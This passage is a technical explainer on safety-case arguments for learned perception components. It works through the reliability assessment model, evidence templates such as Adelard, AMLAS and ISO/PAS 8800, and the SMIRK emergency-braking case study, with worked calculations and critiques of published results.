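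The third step is to estimate the error rate λ_i in each cell. The team draws n random inputs from the cell and calculates the fraction that the network misclassifies. The variance of this estimate is λ_i(1 − λ_i) / (n − 1). If the cell contains data points, their label is the correct one. If they have different labels, which can happen when new data arrive, the team conservatively sets the error rate to 1. If the cell is empty, the team uses the label the network predicts most often there as the correct one.

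Finally, the team multiplies each error rate by the cell's weight and adds up the products:

E[λ] = Σ E[Op_i] E[λ_i]

V[λ] = Σ (E[λ_i]² V[Op_i] + E[Op_i]² V[λ_i] + V[Op_i] V[λ_i])

upper bound = E[λ] + z √V[λ]

E stands for the mean and V for the variance. For 97.5% confidence, z is 1.96, assuming that the estimate follows a normal distribution.

Here is an invented example with only three cells, whose weights the team knows exactly:

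| Cell | Weight | Error rate | Standard error of the error rate | Contribution to pmi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0007 |
| Dusk | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.0025 |
| Night | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.0100 |

The estimated pmi is 0.0132, and three-quarters of it comes from night, the rarest cell. The variance is 0.70² × 0.0005² + 0.25² × 0.002² + 0.05² × 0.03² = 0.0000026. Its square root is 0.0016, so the upper bound is 0.0132 + 1.96 × 0.0016 = 0.0164. Further tests at night would lower this bound more than further tests in either of the other cells.

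### The version for images

A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers. Even dividing the range of each number in half would create 2 to the power of 196,608 cells, far too many to test. Dong and colleagues therefore test only a sample of small regions around images they already have.

They first train a variational autoencoder, in which one network compresses an image into a few numbers and another reconstructs the image from them. They use 8 numbers for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 16 for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. They then estimate the density of the compressed data, which gives each image a weight w_i. The autoencoder turns each compressed point back into a clean image, and they consider all images that differ from it by at most ε in any pixel, a region called a norm ball.

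Errors within a ball can be too rare for random sampling to find. The team therefore uses adaptive multilevel splitting, which at each stage keeps the 10% of copies closest to a misclassification and generates new ones near them. Six stages with a probability of 0.1 each give a probability of one in a million, which the team can estimate with thousands of copies instead of millions. Around one MNIST digit, the estimated error rate was 5.85 × 10⁻¹⁹. This estimate covers only random pixel noise, and unusual handwriting would probably fall outside the ball.

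A formal proof could replace the sampling, but it usually covers a region smaller than the ball. Dong and colleagues suggest a conservative estimate based on the proportion of the ball that the proof covers. For images, this estimate would be far too conservative. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a proof that covers a region with 90% of the ball's radius covers only about 10⁻³⁶ of its volume.

The team picks k balls at random and takes a weighted average:

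E[λ] = Σ w_i λ_i / Σ w_i

V[λ] = [Σ w_i λ_i² / Σ w_i − E[λ]²] / (k − 1)

The formula for the upper bound stays the same.

These weights can make the estimate much too low. The method assumes that the dataset is a random sample of the images in service, so common images already appear in it more often. If the team picks balls at random from this dataset and then gives common images more weight, it counts their frequency twice.

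Suppose that 90% of images are of a common kind that the network always gets right. The other 10% are of a rare kind that it gets wrong one time in ten, so the true pmi is 0.01. If both kinds occupy equally large regions of the compressed space, a common image gets nine times the weight of a rare one. For a dataset of 900 common and 100 rare images, the weighted average is (100 × 1 × 0.1) / (900 × 9 + 100 × 1) = 0.0012, about an eighth of the true pmi. A plain average gives the correct figure of 0.01. The weights would be right if the team had collected images evenly across the compressed space. In general, each weight should be the image's frequency in service divided by its frequency in the dataset.

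The variance formula has a related weakness because it divides by k − 1 no matter how uneven the weights are. If 1% of the balls carry nearly all the weight, the effective sample size is k/100, and the true variance is about 100 times what the formula gives.

### Sub-case SubC11 and its side-claims

In the template by Dong and colleagues, the sub-case SubC11 supports the claim that pmi is at most P_req. It has one branch for each step of the calculation, and the seven assumptions of the RAM become side-claims. In outline, with simplified wording:

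```
SubC11: With confidence 1 − α, pmi is at most P_req.
  Argument: Over the four steps of the RAM.
    Sub-claim: The division into cells is sound.
      Side-claim: Assumption 1.
    Sub-claim: The weights match the operational profile.
      Side-claim: Assumption 2.
    Sub-claim: The error rate of each cell is accurate.
      Side-claims: Assumptions 3, 4 and 5.
    Sub-claim: The total and its upper bound are correct.
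      Side-claims: Assumption 6 and, for images, Assumption 7.
```

Dong and colleagues leave each developer to justify the side-claims. The table gives a testable wording of each claim and suggests how to support or refute it.

| Assumption | Side-claim | What would support it | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Classes are separate, and the data reveal by how much. | Inputs closer together than the cell size have the same correct label. | The closest pair with different labels in a large dataset, which the team rechecks as data arrive | Two nearly identical images with different correct labels |
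| 2. The data represent the operational profile. | The data are a random sample of the inputs in service. | Unlabelled recordings from the real routes, hours and seasons | A training set with equal numbers of each class |
| 3. Each cell has one correct label. | New data points in a cell have the same label as the old ones. | Fresh labelled data | Many cells with mixed labels |
| 4. The network does better than random guessing in every cell. | In every empty cell, the network predicts the correct label most often. | People label a random sample of empty cells. | A region that the network consistently gets wrong |
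| 5. Inputs are evenly distributed within a cell. | Realistic variation gives the same error rate as even random noise. | Repeated photographs of the same scene | Blur or shadow that changes many pixels together |
| 6. The estimates for different cells are independent. | Errors in the estimates don't move together enough to affect the bound. | Similar results with other bandwidths and other days' data | One poor density estimate that shifts thousands of weights |
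| 7. For images, the choice of balls causes most of the uncertainty. | Errors in the weights and in each ball's error rate are small by comparison. | Similar results after retraining the autoencoder | A new autoencoder that moves pmi beyond the old bound |

Balanced training sets violate Assumption 2, but this is easier to fix than most of the other problems because the density estimate needs only unlabelled recordings.

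Assumption 5 matters more for a camera on a vehicle than for points in a square. Rain, glare and motion blur change large parts of an image at once, in ways that independent pixel noise almost never reproduces. Dong and colleagues allow another distribution if the team has evidence for it. The team could, for example, generate the copies with a realistic simulation of blur.

Assumption 6 can't be exactly true because all the weights come from a single density estimate and must add up to 1. The practical issue is how much this affects the bound.

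For some claims about the density estimate, the template also refers to general work on assuring learned models, because the estimate is learned from data. The safety case for the detector therefore depends on a second learned model and, for images, on a third, the autoencoder. If the autoencoder discards a detail that matters, such as a white cane, the density estimate can't reflect how common that detail is.

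### Checking the published bounds

For the Siemens data, Dong and colleagues report a mean of 0.004891, a variance of 0.000004 and a 97.5% upper bound of 0.004899. Their formula uses the square root of the variance, which is 0.002, so the bound should be 0.004891 + 1.96 × 0.002 = 0.0088. The published figure is instead the mean plus 1.96 times the listed variance. The other two synthetic datasets show the same discrepancy, allowing for rounding:

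| Dataset | Mean | Listed variance | Published bound | Bound by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 0.004891 | 0.000004 | 0.004899 | 0.0088 |
| Sparse | 0.008290 | 0.000014 | 0.008319 | 0.0156 |
| Dense | 0.005249 | 0.000002 | 0.005252 | 0.0080 |

Either the column holds standard deviations, in which case the bounds follow from the formula, or the bounds are too tight.

A rough calculation supports the first explanation. Suppose the whole estimated pmi comes from 600 equally weighted cells, each with an error rate of one half measured on 1,000 samples. If the sampling errors are independent, the total has a standard deviation of about 0.000006, which is close to the listed 0.000004 and far below 0.002. With only 100 samples per cell, the standard deviation would still be just 0.00002.

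If the column holds standard deviations, the bounds are this narrow only because of Assumption 6. In the rough calculation, independent errors mostly cancel. If they all went in the same direction, the standard deviation would be about 25 times larger.

### Errors that hide in empty cells

On the Siemens data, the network misclassified 1.8% of the test points, almost four times the estimated pmi of 0.49% and well above the 0.88% bound that follows from the larger reading of the variance. If the test points are a random sample from the operational profile, 1.8% is a direct estimate of pmi. So the RAM probably underestimates pmi here.

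Dong and colleagues attribute the gap to the network's robustness, because it rarely changes its answer within a cell. Robustness explains the low estimate, but not why the network gets so many test points wrong. The treatment of empty cells could explain both. If the network gives every input in an empty cell the same wrong label, that label wins the majority vote, and the estimated error rate for that cell is 0 when it should be 1.

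Suppose the correct boundary between red and green runs down the square at 0.500, but the network puts it at 0.522. If inputs are equally likely everywhere, pmi is 0.022. Suppose also that the strip between the two boundaries contains no data. In five columns of cells, every prediction is wrong, but the vote counts them all as correct. The team finds errors only in the column that the network's boundary runs through, where half the predictions count as wrong. This adds 0.5 × 0.004 = 0.002, so the estimate is 11 times too low. In effect, the team has measured how many cells the network's boundary crosses instead of how far it is from the correct boundary.

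The other synthetic datasets fit this explanation. Sparse data leave more cells empty, so more errors can go undetected in them. On the sparse dataset, the test error was 8.0%, almost ten times the estimated pmi of 0.83%. On the dense dataset, the test error was 0.79% and the estimated pmi was 0.52%.

Assumption 4 is also too weak if there are more than two classes. With ten classes, random guessing is right 10% of the time. Suppose that in one cell, the network gives the correct label to 20% of inputs and the same wrong label to 60%. It does better than random, but its most common prediction is wrong, so the team would estimate an error rate of 40% when the true rate is 80%. The side-claim in the table therefore requires the correct label to be the most common prediction.

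Zhao, Huang and colleagues raised this problem in 2021. Dong and colleagues reply that if the network is fairly good overall, errors in an empty cell should be rare enough for the vote to work. They accept that this is a strong assumption if there are "failure regions" where the network does worse than random guessing. A team would then have to find a new way to detect such regions or pay people to label more cells.

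Human labelling would work, but it would remove much of the method's advantage. A team could check the vote by picking empty cells at random, in proportion to their weights, and asking people for the correct labels. If they find no mistakes in 300 cells, the team can say with 95% confidence that the vote mislabels at most about 1% of the weight in empty cells. If most of the weight is in empty cells and P_req is 0.0002, the team needs about 15,000 correct labels, as many as for a direct test.

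The version for images has no empty cells because every ball surrounds an existing image. But the team still never tests the kinds of image that are missing from the dataset.

### Results from 2021 to 2023

Dong and colleagues compared ordinary image classifiers with adversarially trained ones, which are trained on images deliberately altered to mislead them.

| Dataset and training | Test error | Estimated pmi |
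|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal | 0.0235 | 0.000474 |
| MNIST, adversarial | 0.0212 | 0.000177 |
| CIFAR-10, normal | 0.0854 | 0.3152 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 0.1628 | 0.0968 |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training nearly doubled the test error but cut the estimated pmi by more than two-thirds, so which network appears more reliable depends on the measure used. The normal network is better if the images in service look like the unaltered test images, but the adversarially trained one is probably better if they contain as much noise as the altered copies. A developer can find out which case applies only by examining real images from the camera.

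The MNIST estimate for the normal network is about a fiftieth of its test error. Dong and colleagues attribute the low pmi estimates for MNIST to very uneven weights, and the double counting of common images would also lower them. The choice of images may lower them too. The estimate used 70,000 balls, which is the size of the whole dataset, including 60,000 training images. If the balls came from the whole dataset, about six in seven surrounded an image the network was trained on.

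The estimates also depend heavily on the version of the method. In 2021, Zhao, Huang and colleagues tested the most probable cells instead of a random sample of balls, and estimated 0.0365 for MNIST and 0.2344 for CIFAR-10. The MNIST estimate is 77 times the later figure for normal training. Differences of this size matter far more than the width of the bound.

The RAM did pass one check, in which Dong and colleagues applied it to CORONET, a decision tree that predicts COVID-19 severity in cancer patients from 11 inputs. The result agreed with simple random sampling using 100,000 samples. This supports the RAM's sampling and arithmetic, at least for a small model.

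The same study covers two object detectors, both versions of YOLOv3. One ran on the simulated underwater vehicle whose hazard analysis produced the requirement for a reliable classifier. It had to recognise six objects in a tank, including a pipe, a gas tank and the docking cage. Dong and colleagues compressed its images to 8 numbers, used balls with a radius of 0.06 and found that adversarial training lowered the estimated pmi. On the test images, it also reduced the mean average precision from 0.917 to 0.854. (This is a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right.)

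The estimate excludes images that contained more than one kind of object, so that each image has a single correct label. It therefore doesn't cover cluttered scenes, in which a vehicle might confuse one object with another. Nor does pmi measure localisation, although a vehicle needs an accurate bounding box to steer into the docking cage. The detector's average precision for the cage was 0.91 when a box needed an IoU of 0.5 to count as correct, but only 0.34 when it needed 0.75.

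The second detector ran on a real Jackal ground robot and had to recognise five traffic signs. Adversarial training cut its mean average precision on the test images from 0.988 to 0.801, and its score for the one-way sign from 0.99 to 0.52. Dong and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can make a detector less reliable if it lowers accuracy too much. They express this as a conceptual formula, reliability = generalisability × robustness. If a detector is wrong about an image, giving the same answer for every altered copy does not make it more reliable.

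### Methods for object detectors in 2026

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) keeps the weighted sum but replaces the tiny cells with situations people can recognise, such as "rain, strong wind, night". It estimates the failure rate in each situation from field data, which the detector can collect in shadow mode, running on the vehicle without controlling it. This avoids r-separation, autoencoders and artificial noise, but the team has to find out when the detector was wrong in the field.

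For each situation, CUBICS divides a total of 1 among belief in success, belief in failure and uncertainty. After N observations with two possible outcomes, the uncertainty is normally 2 / (N + 2). With 998 successes and no failures, it is 0.002. If the team starts from even odds, the expected failure probability is half that, 0.001.

The method handles a lack of data much better than a majority vote does. In a situation with no observations, the uncertainty is 1 and the expected failure probability is 0.5. If that situation makes up 2% of operation, it adds 0.01 to the overall estimate. The team can see that it needs more data for that situation.

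Herd and colleagues tried CUBICS on a YOLOv12 detector with BDD100K, a public set of driving videos, and reported detailed results for its detection of people. They compared CUBICS with a single overall failure rate and found that the overall rate hid weak spots and gaps in the data. Salako and Muhammad likewise restrict their assessment to one "operational slice" at a time, such as dry urban roads by day at 10 to 15 metres per second.

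Situations are much larger than cells, and the failure rate may vary within them. "Rain at night" includes both a pedestrian under a street lamp and one in dark clothes on an unlit road. CUBICS also calculates how common a combination is by multiplying the separate frequencies, which assumes that the conditions are independent. If 10% of operation is in rain and 20% is at night, the calculation gives 2% for rain at night. But if half the rain falls at night, the true figure is 5%, and the detector's errors in those conditions get less than half the weight they should.

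*Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) infers overall behaviour from local tests, as the RAM does, but specifically for object detectors. It estimates how a fixed detector behaves at different confidence thresholds, and it groups conditions by their effect on the detector instead of by their appearance. Conditions that look different may cause the same errors, so this grouping could help a team define situations with a more even failure rate.

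Neither the RAM nor pmi covers all the ways a detector can fail. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) uses a broader definition of failure for a robot that handles used laptops. It sorts the errors that altered images cause into missed, mislocalised, misclassified and ambiguous detections. For the most robust detector, about 10.4% of the alterations caused a failure. The 2,941 harmful alterations produced 4,114 failures, so some caused more than one. Because the method searches for harmful alterations, this percentage doesn't estimate how often the detector fails in use. A team could use the same four categories in the third step of the RAM if it drew the alterations at random from those the camera is likely to produce.

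## Attaching evidence to the claims it can support

Direct tests and robustness tests both produce a report, which the team attaches to a claim using evidence incorporation, one of CAE's five blocks. The claim should state only what the report directly shows. Because the report itself may be wrong, Bloomfield and colleagues split the block into two parts, one requiring that the evidence purport to show that the claim is true and the other that the evidence be trustworthy.

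For the delivery robot, whose figures are still invented, the expanded block under claim R2 might look like this:

```
R2: The detector classified all 14,978 test inputs correctly.
  Argument: Evidence incorporation.
    Claim E1: The test report lists 14,978 inputs and no errors.
      Evidence: The test report.
    Claim E2: The test report is trustworthy.
      Relevant: It describes the detector version that R2 is about.
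      Traceable: Each result leads back to a stored image and its label.
      Sound process: Trained reviewers who did not build the detector
                     checked every image.
```

Anyone can check E1 by reading the report, but E2 takes more work to check. Even a careful report on version 3.0 can't support a claim about version 3.1, and an assessor can't recheck the results without the stored images. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest supporting E2 with evidence of good process, competent people, adequate security, and tools that record which version of each file the team used.

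### Where to stop

E2 needs evidence of its own, such as the reviewers' training records. Those records have to be trustworthy too, and so does whatever supports them. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that this can become "horribly recursive". They suggest moving arguments that many reports depend on, such as those about how a laboratory handles its data, into one separate claim. This avoids repetition, but the evidence for the new claim still needs its own support.

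A sensible place to stop is where an easy check can measure the remaining doubt. For example, if the robot's team worries that its reviewers overlook errors, it could plant 100 known detector errors among the images they check. If the reviewers catch all 100, the team can say with 95% confidence that they overlook at most about 3% of such errors. To allow for this, the team would lengthen the test from 14,978 encounters to about 15,440. The planted errors have to be as hard to spot as real ones, and two separate 95% statements together guarantee only 90% confidence. Another training certificate would not have let the team calculate this adjustment. Where no such check exists, the writer should record what remains in doubt as an assumption, so that an assessor can dispute it.

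### Adelard's sensor template

A single trustworthy report is rarely enough, and the Adelard template for a learned sensor shows how to combine several kinds of evidence. It first separates the learned part from conventional matters such as heat, humidity and hardware failure, which engineers can test on a bench. The claim about the learned part then has two branches. In outline, with shortened wording:

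```
SM1.1: The learned component has property P.
  Argument: Combination of two sources of confidence.
    Side-claim SC6: The way of combining them is valid.
    SCONF1: Development gives confidence in P.
      The algorithm is suitable.
      The software platform and tools are sound (separate sub-case).
      The data are adequate.
      The training process is of good quality.
    SCONF2: Real and simulated trials give confidence in P.
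```

Bloomfield and colleagues call SC6 extremely important and technically challenging. Development evidence consists mostly of facts about people, documents and data, while trials produce error counts. No formula converts a well-kept training log into an error rate. They propose using the confidence from development as the prior for a method such as conservative Bayesian inference, and SC6 must then justify that prior.

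SC6 also has to rule out mistakes that affect both branches. Suppose the labelling guide omits people in wheelchairs. An audit of the development process finds that the staff followed the guide, and the trials find no missed wheelchair users because nobody labelled any. Both branches look sound because of the same omission. A useful wording for SC6 would therefore include something like "no error in the labelling rules, the simulator or the test software could make both branches look better than they are", which an assessor could refute with one example.

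### Four layers of evidence

Bloomfield and colleagues also sort the evidence by the environment it comes from:

| Layer | Example | What it can support | What it can't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | A score on a public set of photographs | The software works, runs fast enough and can learn new tasks. | An error rate on the vehicle's own routes |
| Development | Tests on the team's own labelled images | The trained detector can do this particular task. | Performance in conditions missing from the images |
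| Simulated | Staged near-collisions in a virtual town | The system copes with dangerous situations, which the team can repeat exactly. | Performance with real light, weather and sensors |
| Real | Trials on a test track or on roads | The detector copes with real input, including surprises. | Performance in events too rare or dangerous to appear in the trials |

A team gains realism but loses control as it moves down the table. Engineers can record everything in a simulator and easily find the cause of a failure, but they can do neither on the road, where trials may also put other people at risk. A compromise is to run the network on the vehicle's own computer while feeding it simulated images. This tests the processor and the timing, but the images may still be unrealistic. Bloomfield and colleagues mention simulations with blocky objects, moving trees and pedestrians who run impossibly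 fast. A detector trained on these may learn the wrong behaviour.

Ideally, a chain of models would connect the layers, so that a score on public photographs contributed a known amount to the final error rate. Bloomfield and colleagues draw such a chain but concede that the measures used at each level are hard to compare and combine. Without such a chain, a team can use the lower layers to find faults and justify its prior confidence, but to support the number in the reliability claim, it needs results that match real use.

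### What detection scores leave out

The example claims that Bloomfield and colleagues wrote for their template show the trouble with the measures most clearly. The performance figures in these claims are outdated, because they come from 2021 or earlier and several describe YOLOv3, whereas Herd and colleagues were using YOLOv12 in 2026. But a writer can still make the same mistakes with a better detector's scores.

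One piece of evidence is that YOLOv3 processes at least 20 images per second with a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.5 on COCO, a public set of everyday photographs. mAP is based on recall, the fraction of real objects that the detector finds, and precision, the fraction of its detections that are right. Both depend on the confidence threshold, so average precision takes the mean precision over all levels of recall. COCO's main score averages this over object classes and ten intersection-over-union (IoU) thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

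The mAP score covers all thresholds, although a vehicle runs at only one, and it gives giraffes as much weight as pedestrians. A mAP of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that the detector is right half the time. Bloomfield and colleagues use the mAP result to support claims about speed and software quality, but think it is unlikely to support any claim about predictions in a particular application. They think average recall may be more useful, since missing an object is usually worse than a false detection. The best average recall on COCO at the time was 0.69, even with 100 detections allowed per image. They judged this at least ten times too poor for a vehicle that relied on the detector alone.

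Their second example is closer to the application. YOLOv3, trained and tested on traffic lights, had a recall of at least 0.87 with a precision of at least 0.85. The corresponding claim is that it identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. This needs two further claims, that the lights in the test resemble those in service and that later retraining has not made the detector worse. The wording is also slightly inaccurate, because recall is the percentage of lights detected, which can differ from the percentage of images when an image contains several lights.

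There is a similar mistake in an example claim about a pedestrian tracker that followed 41% of pedestrians and lost 19%. The claim is that the system identifies 80% of pedestrians who are visible for at least a second. This counts the remaining 40%, who were neither properly tracked nor lost, as successes.

The third example combines two cameras, each with a recall of 0.85. Each camera misses 15% of vehicles, so if their failures are independent, both miss 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of vehicles, which Bloomfield and colleagues round to 2%. The evidence they require includes test results demonstrating independence. To see why, suppose one vehicle in ten is hard to see and each camera misses 90% of these. To miss 15% overall, each camera must also miss 6.7% of the others. If the failures are independent within each group, both cameras miss 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.067² = 8.5% of vehicles, almost four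 times the 2.25% calculated above. If the cameras miss exactly the same vehicles, the joint rate is 15%, and the second camera does not improve recall.

The remaining error rate, described by Bloomfield and colleagues, is closer to what a safety case needs. It is the share of all inputs that a network classifies wrongly with confidence above a chosen threshold. The idea is that the vehicle can slow down when the network is unsure, so only confident errors are dangerous. A network that is never confident would score zero but leave the vehicle stationary, so the measure is paired with the share of inputs classified correctly with confidence. On a set of German traffic signs, some methods kept confident errors below 0.1% while classifying over 80% of the signs correctly and with confidence. This works for a classifier that always receives a sign. It is less useful for a detector, because when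 a detector fails to draw a box around an object, there is no confidence score to prompt the vehicle to slow down.

For missed objects, it is better to count the failures that would make the machine act wrongly, as Salay and colleagues did with their 14 missed frames. Suitable measures include misses within braking distance, misses in several frames of a short sequence, and position errors in centimetres. These measures depend on the vehicle's speed and brakes, so they are not useful for ranking detectors in general, which is perhaps why they are less common.

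### AMLAS: evidence from each stage of development

Adelard's templates list the evidence but say less about who should produce it and when. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, make this criticism of both the Adelard template and the one by Dong and colleagues. Their own method, AMLAS, comes from the University of York and covers six stages of development. Each stage produces records and a piece of the safety argument, in GSN notation. Their worked example is a detector that must recognise stop signs:

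1. **Scoping.** Safety engineers decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable and turn this into requirements for the detector. It must detect a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres (SR1), falsely report one in less than 1% of frames (SR2), and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position (SR3).
2. **Requirements.** The team translates these into terms that suit machine learning. The mAP for stop signs must be at least 0.90 (MLR1), and it must stay there across a stated range of rain, fog, glare, darkness, damage and obstruction (MLR2).
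3. **Data.** The team writes requirements for data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. It then collects separate sets for development, internal testing and verification.
4. **Learning.** Developers train many candidate models, log the reason for each decision, and use the internal test data to choose the model with the best trade-off between missed and false signs.
5. **Verification.** People who did not develop the model test it on the verification data, and may add formal proofs of robustness.
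6. **Deployment.** Engineers check the model on the vehicle's own hardware and arrange to monitor it in use. In the example, the vehicle needs a lighter software library that stores the network's weights less precisely, so the team repeats the verification tests there.

The method's main strength is that its argument covers whether the evidence can be trusted. Besides the claim that the model passed its tests, the argument includes claims that the testers were independent, the test data were sufficient and the test platform resembled the real one. E2 needs the same kinds of claim, and the team collects the records for them during the work instead of trying to reconstruct them afterwards.

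The weakest step in the example is the move from the first stage to the second. Suppose a detector finds 90% of stop signs, draws perfect boxes around them and never raises a false alarm, but can't find the other 10% at any threshold. Its average precision is 0.90, so it meets MLR1, but it fails SR1, which requires 95%. Paterson and colleagues say the team must justify the mAP limit by showing that it satisfies all three safety requirements. For position, they propose showing that a box that fails the IoU limit also fails the 1.2-metre limit. Safety requires the converse, that every box more than 1.2 metres out also fails the IoU limit, because otherwise a box could pass the test and still place the sign in the wrong lane.

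SR1 is a per-frame rate, so a detector can also meet it while missing one sign in 20 in every frame where that sign appears. At ten frames per second, SR2's 1% rate means a false stop sign every ten seconds on average. The software that combines the frames has to filter out these false signs, so the case needs evidence about that software too.

Paterson and colleagues want the verification data to over-represent difficult cases, so a team that must meet a P_req needs a separate test set that matches the operational profile. Paterson and colleagues also list two open questions: how to define precise metrics for safety requirements, and how to justify the data requirements from a safety perspective.

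### From ISO/PAS 8800 work products to claims

A car manufacturer that follows ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI in road vehicles, has to produce a set of documents called work products. BSI, the British standards body, published an example in January 2025 of how to turn them into a safety argument. Its author, Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, uses the same stop-sign detector as the AMLAS paper, of which he is a co-author. The mapping is roughly this:

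| Phase | Work products | Claim they support | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements | Definition of the input space, AI safety requirements, known insufficiencies | The component meets its safety requirements in a stated environment. | SR1 to SR3 |
| Design | Architecture, development process, finished component | The technical requirements capture the safety requirements, and the development was appropriate. | MLR1, MLR2 and the development log |
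| Data | Dataset requirements, dataset lifecycle, safety analyses, evidence from each phase | The data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. | About 52,000 German images in 43 classes |
| Verification and validation | Verification report, integrated system, validation report | The component meets its requirements on new data, and so does the whole system. | mAP of at least 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5 |

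A manufacturer could complete every document in the second column and still have a weak case. In the example, the vehicle is for British roads but the images come from Germany, so the team removes signs that don't exist in Britain. This meets the requirement that the images contain only signs found on British roads. But another requirement calls for equal numbers of every sign in the British regulations, which include far more than 43, and removing signs doesn't add the British ones that Germany lacks. German traffic also drives on the right, so signs will tend to be on the other side of the picture. The data may be good enough for stop signs alone, which look much the same in both countries, but the safety case needs an argument for this.

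The set also contained too few images of heavy rain. The team made more with generative AI and checked a random sample for realism. That is a reasonable way to fill the gap, but trusting the evidence now also requires trusting a second learned model.

To be useful, the haze result needs another claim, backed by measurements, that relates the test's haze scale to the fog levels in the list of operating conditions. The list describes fog as none, low, medium or high, whereas the test increases haze on a numerical scale, and the chosen model keeps a mAP of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5. Without that claim, nobody can tell whether 0.5 is light mist or dense fog. If it is light mist, the manufacturer could forbid the vehicle to drive in anything thicker. Hawkins mentions such limits as a possible outcome of verification.

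The wording of a requirement can itself be misread. In Hawkins's version of SR2, the detector "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame" where none exists. A literal reader could conclude that false detections are allowed in up to 99% of frames, but the AMLAS wording shows that he means less than 1%.

The example covers one pass through the lifecycle and only some of the specification's requirements. It stops after component verification, so it doesn't show what a convincing validation report for the whole system would contain.

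### SMIRK: a complete case with real test results

The stop-sign detector is an illustration of AMLAS by its inventors. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* is a stronger test of the method, because a Swedish team from research and industry built a working system, applied all six stages and published everything, including the data. The inventors ran a workshop for the team but did not take part in the project.

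SMIRK is an emergency braking system for a simulated car. When the radar finds an object that the car will hit within four seconds, the software sends the latest camera image to a YOLOv5 detector. If the detector recognises a pedestrian, a "safety cage" checks the result before the car brakes. The cage contains an autoencoder, which reconstructs unfamiliar objects badly, so a large error suggests that the object is not a pedestrian. The cage also applies simple rules, such as rejecting a detected pedestrian that appears to be in mid-air.

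The team kept the operating conditions as easy as possible: a rural road in clear daylight, a speed of at most 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is always upright. Even so, the safety case has 34 artefacts. Twelve are argument patterns and the arguments based on them. The rest include requirements, descriptions, datasets, logs and the model, and only four contain test results for the data, the model or the complete system.

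For the images, the team used eight simulated people in 616 scenarios each. It divided the people between the datasets, so the detector never saw the three in the verification set during development, and engineers from a separate company ran the verification. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* reports these results:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
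| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The last row contradicts the team's conclusion that SMIRK meets all its requirements. In 99% of five-frame sequences, the system must not miss a pedestrian in more than one frame, so at most 1% of sequences may fail. The results table uses a limit of 3% instead, and the 2.3% result passes only under that limit. If 1% is correct, neither version of the system meets every requirement, because the detector alone has too many false detections and the caged version has too many repeated misses. A reviewer can find this discrepancy only by tracing the limit from the requirement to the test report. To its credit, the team published enough to make that possible.

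The first row has a harmless mistake. The team divided the correct detections by all the images, including about 5,900 without pedestrians. Dividing by only the images with pedestrians gives rates of 99.9% and 98.0%.

The cage's effect on missed pedestrians is more worrying. It increased misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927, with no extra misses further away. Of the 2,762 extra misses, 2,546 involved a single simulated person, the construction worker. The people in the training images wore casual or business clothes, so his work clothes probably led the autoencoder to flag him as unlike its training data. Once the cage has rejected an object, it keeps rejecting that object in later frames, so the consequences could be worse than you would expect from the percentages. The team added the cage to prevent needless braking, but it could also stop the car from braking for a road worker.

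Some false detections in the table would not cause needless braking, because the team counted a box as false if its IoU was below 0.5, even if it contained part of a real pedestrian. After the cage removed the cubes and pyramids, the remaining false detections were mainly inaccurate boxes on distant children, for whom braking would have been correct. Misunderstandings about this were common enough that the team recommends internal training on what the measures mean.

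Tests of the complete system went better. From 2,430 combinations of pedestrian, position, speed and angle, the team chose 25 scenarios that include every pair of values at least once. SMIRK began to brake at the first opportunity in all 25, four of which included the construction worker. The car still hit the pedestrian in two of the 25. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, which had barely slowed before the impact. In the other, the car had slowed from 11 to about 3 metres per second. No detector could have prevented these collisions, and they don't violate the safety requirement, which is to brake when a collision is imminent. SMIRK also ignored simple shapes in all 13 scenarios designed to provoke needless braking, and passed repeats of the scenarios with slightly altered values.

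These tests are good evidence that the components work together, but weak evidence about how often they fail. Even if the 25 scenarios were a random sample of encounters, 25 successes would only let us conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 11%.

The simulator makes some evidence easier to trust. It knows where every pedestrian is, so the labels are exact. But it leaves open whether any of the results apply to a real road:

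- Nothing appears in the simulated world unless somebody puts it there. SMIRK's only non-pedestrians are five basic shapes, so the low rate of false detections says little about dogs, bins or shadows.
- All the pedestrians have the same radar signature and all the shapes share another, simpler one. The team accepts that more realistic signatures might have changed the results.
- A different simulator might also have changed them. In earlier work, members of the team ran very similar tests in two simulators and got considerably different results.

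The team expects SMIRK's requirements to carry over to a real car, and the data and deployment stages to change most. The safety case would then need a substitution step from the simulated car to the real one, and only trials with real cameras and radar could support that step's side-claim.

### A filled-in evidence table

A table like this lets a reviewer check each claim without reading the whole case. The evidence depends on the trust claims, some of which are false or not yet supported. The robot's figures are invented, and the camera figures are Adelard's illustration.

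| Claim | Required number | Evidence | Trust claim | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's detector classified every test input correctly. | No errors in 14,978 inputs | Test report | The reviewers noticed every detector error. | The planted-error check allows for up to 3% overlooked. |
| SMIRK finds pedestrians within 80 m. | At least 93% | 94.4% with the safety cage | Independent engineers tested it on people absent from the training data. | There were only three people, all in simulated daylight. |
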